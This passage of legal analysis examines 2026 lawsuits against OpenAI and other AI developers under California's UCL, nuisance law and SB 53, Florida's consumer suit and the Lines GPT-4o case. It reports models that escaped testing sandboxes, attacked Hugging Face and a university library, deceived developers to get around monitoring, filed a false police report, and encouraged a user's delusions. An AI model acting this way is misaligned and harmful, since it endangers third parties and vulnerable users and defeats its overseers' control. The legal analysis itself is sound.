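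California probably needs the nuisance claim, or the UCL's separate ban on unfair practices, to get court orders about how OpenAI tests its models. An order to change the testing has to rest on something wrong with the testing itself, and OpenAI could cure a deception by deleting the false sentence without changing its tests.

### Where SB 53 fits

California brought claims under the UCL and public nuisance law but did not bring a separate claim under SB 53. SB 53 could still matter because the state can enforce it through the UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices.

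If the state relies on SB 53, it will have to prove that the models in the July test were trained with more than 10^26 operations, or that OpenAI's assurances covered other models that were. It will also have to link the assurances to catastrophic risk. The damage to Hugging Face was far below $1 billion, but SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, even if no catastrophe has happened. The statute lists loss of control as one of the dangers, and a claim that sandboxes stop models from escaping is about loss of control.

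OpenAI could then invoke the good-faith exception by arguing that it honestly and reasonably believed its sandbox and monitoring worked. Several weeks of missed warning signs would make that argument harder to support, especially if the alerts were in a log that nobody read.

The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework covers only the framework a developer publishes under the statute, so breaking an internal engineering rule would violate that duty only if the framework incorporated the rule.

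By leaving SB 53 out of its case, the state can avoid arguments about training computation, the definition of catastrophic risk and the good-faith exception. It only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. But it gives up the chance to seek SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation and to get the first court ruling on what the statute's bans mean.

Leaving SB 53 out would not mean Bonta thinks OpenAI complied with it. Plaintiffs often choose the claim that is easiest to prove, and in California they can normally amend a complaint once without permission before the defendant responds. His office also seems interested in the new laws, since it planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce them, according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

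SB 53 may also not have required OpenAI to disclose most of the 80 incidents to anyone. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even when an incident counts, the report goes to the state, not to the public.

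### OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California

California may have another way to enforce OpenAI's safety promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta was one of the officials who had to approve OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring of its for-profit business, and he did so after signing a binding agreement with the company. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

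Unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, OpenAI's promises to California were made in exchange for something, the state's clearance, and an identifiable party can enforce them. In a contract claim, California would have to prove what OpenAI promised and that OpenAI did not do it. It would not have to prove that OpenAI deceived anyone, that the promise mattered to customers or that the company never meant to keep it.

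Suppose the committee never reviewed the models in the July test. If the agreement requires a review of every model, including experimental ones, OpenAI breached it even if it never made a false statement to the public. If "each model" means only models that OpenAI releases, there was no breach. There may also have been no breach if the committee reviewed the test and wrongly approved it, because a promise to review a model doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

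The state would struggle to put a dollar value on a missing review, so it would more likely ask a court to order OpenAI to hold the reviews than seek damages. ChatGPT's users and companies like Hugging Face generally could not sue under the agreement unless the parties had meant to give them that right.

Neither of the two claims California filed in November was for breach of contract. The state may have found no breach, or it may have wanted broader orders than the agreement would support. The agreement could still help its UCL claim. If OpenAI publicly cited the committee as a safeguard while the committee was not reviewing the models under test, California could challenge that statement as deceptive.

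### Four advocacy groups against five developers

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI filed a UCL suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. They asked for a court order, not money. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development.

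The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies are building systems they do not understand and cannot reliably control, and that they have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. The groups describe the systems as "already autonomously breaking the law". Their examples include the attack on Hugging Face, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

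The groups must first show that they have standing, the right to bring the case. None of the attacks they describe was on them, so it is not obvious that they lost money or property, as Proposition 64 requires. Their best precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association rely on the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy. An organization can count such costs if the practice threatened a mission it already had and the costs did not come from preparing the lawsuit.

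A group that already worked on AI safety and paid staff to respond to the escapes might have standing, but one that took up the subject shortly before suing would have more trouble. The defendants could also demand proof of the harm each company caused. Staff time spent responding to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for example, would not obviously give a group standing to sue Meta.

The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings and say the companies "are not wrong". They quote Altman's 2015 prediction that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

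These warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger, which helps the groups argue that continuing is unfair. But they would hurt a claim that the companies deceived the public about it, because it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a risk that its chief executive describes in interviews. Groups that were already convinced of the danger would also struggle to claim that reassuring statements had fooled them.

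But a general warning does not excuse a specific false claim. A skydiving school that warns customers they could die still may not claim to have inspected a parachute that nobody looked at, and the warning makes the inspection more important to them. Altman's prediction likewise would not excuse a false claim that a model had passed its containment tests, and it might help prove that the claim was material. California's deception claim is therefore easier to maintain than one about the danger of AI in general, because it concerns particular assurances about testing.

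Even if the groups have standing and prove unfair conduct, they must still persuade a judge to stop five companies from developing new models. California courts can decline to issue UCL orders that would require judges to regulate a complicated industry. The defendants will probably also argue that the Legislature considered catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53 and chose disclosure over a ban. A narrower order, such as one against testing models with internet access, would be easier to defend.

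### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida's case is about the product OpenAI sells. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page for parents, followed by the words "Not so." The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two each for negligence and product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

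Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to families as safe for teenagers, although the free version did not check users' ages and parental controls worked only if a parent and child linked their accounts. It also alleges that OpenAI's advertisements promoted ChatGPT as reliable help with health care, bookkeeping and running a 2,000-acre farm, and did not disclose that it makes mistakes. The state describes several deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT, including that of a Texas teenager who had asked about combining two drugs.

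Florida cites an international study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, but that study covered several companies' assistants and does not show how often ChatGPT gets farm records wrong. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" may be puffery. OpenAI can also point to ChatGPT's notice warning users to check its answers. The claims about teenagers are stronger evidence because they are more specific and a court can compare them with how the age checks and parental controls worked.

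Consumer law fits these claims much better than it fits claims about catastrophic risk. A mother might read that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers and let her son use it. OpenAI wrote the claim to win users like her, it affected her decision, and her own family bears the harm if it is false. She could also have protected her son by choosing another product, whereas switching would not protect a subscriber worried about pathogens.

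Evidence about child safety is also easier to get than evidence about containment. Florida's investigators can open an account, give a child's age and see what happens, but they cannot run OpenAI's containment tests and would need the company's records to learn the results.

Florida must still prove that OpenAI's marketing was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. Florida law requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so the FTC's three-part test is likely to guide the case. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). To get that penalty, it must show OpenAI knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive. The fraud claim requires more, including proof that someone relied on a false statement. To hold Altman personally liable, Florida must show that he took part in the deception or controlled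 it.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, using the same outside lawyers and large passages of identical text, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. These suits are also mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users, but some of their claims bear more directly on frontier AI. Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states also allege that OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research was part of a false appearance of safety.

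The states make clever use of the pledge by presenting it as part of an overall impression that OpenAI put safety first. A consumer claim based only on the pledge would be weak on materiality, but the states' case does not depend on the pledge alone. They still have to prove that OpenAI broke the pledge or never meant to keep it, so they cannot avoid the dispute over what 20% meant.

### GPT-4o and the week of testing

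Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had encouraged his delusion that he was Jesus for weeks. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* on his behalf connects the alleged encouragement to how OpenAI tested the model before releasing it on May 13, 2024.

According to Lines, Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat a Google announcement by a day, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI allegedly squeezed the model's safety testing into one week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4. An unnamed employee quoted in Lines said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and concluded, "We basically failed at the process." The complaint takes these details largely from news reports with anonymous sources.

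OpenAI told the Washington Post in 2024 that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It later reported in GPT-4o's system card that outside testers had started working with early versions of the model in March 2024. Both accounts could be accurate if the week of testing was only the final round. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities became apparent only after two months, so a short final round might still have been too little.

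Rushed testing is not itself a false statement, so Lines must also identify an assurance that the testing contradicted. He quotes OpenAI's April 2023 claim to have become "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment" of its models. OpenAI made that claim more than a year before it released GPT-4o, so a hurried launch in 2024 is weak evidence that the claim was false when made. A May 2024 statement that OpenAI had thoroughly tested GPT-4o would help his case far more.

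Lines has a better chance of meeting Proposition 64's requirements than the advocacy groups do, because he upgraded to a paid subscription in 2024. But he must show that he saw OpenAI's safety claims and relied on them when he paid. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under the UCL, so any compensation for his injuries would have to come from his product liability and negligence claims, most of which do not require a false statement.

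Those claims also raise a timing problem. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in November 2024 and January 2025, so the version Lines was using in March 2025 was not the one it had tested in May 2024. He would have to show that longer testing before launch would have revealed a fault that was still there ten months later. He also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission described an update from late April 2025, after his suicide attempt, but it may help him show that OpenAI was not testing for that kind of behavior.

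Tech Justice Law has brought more than a dozen cases against OpenAI in California state courts, and Bernard and Hendrix report that many of them are now coordinated in a single proceeding. If the judge lets the plaintiffs obtain internal documents, the test schedule for GPT-4o could become evidence in all of them.
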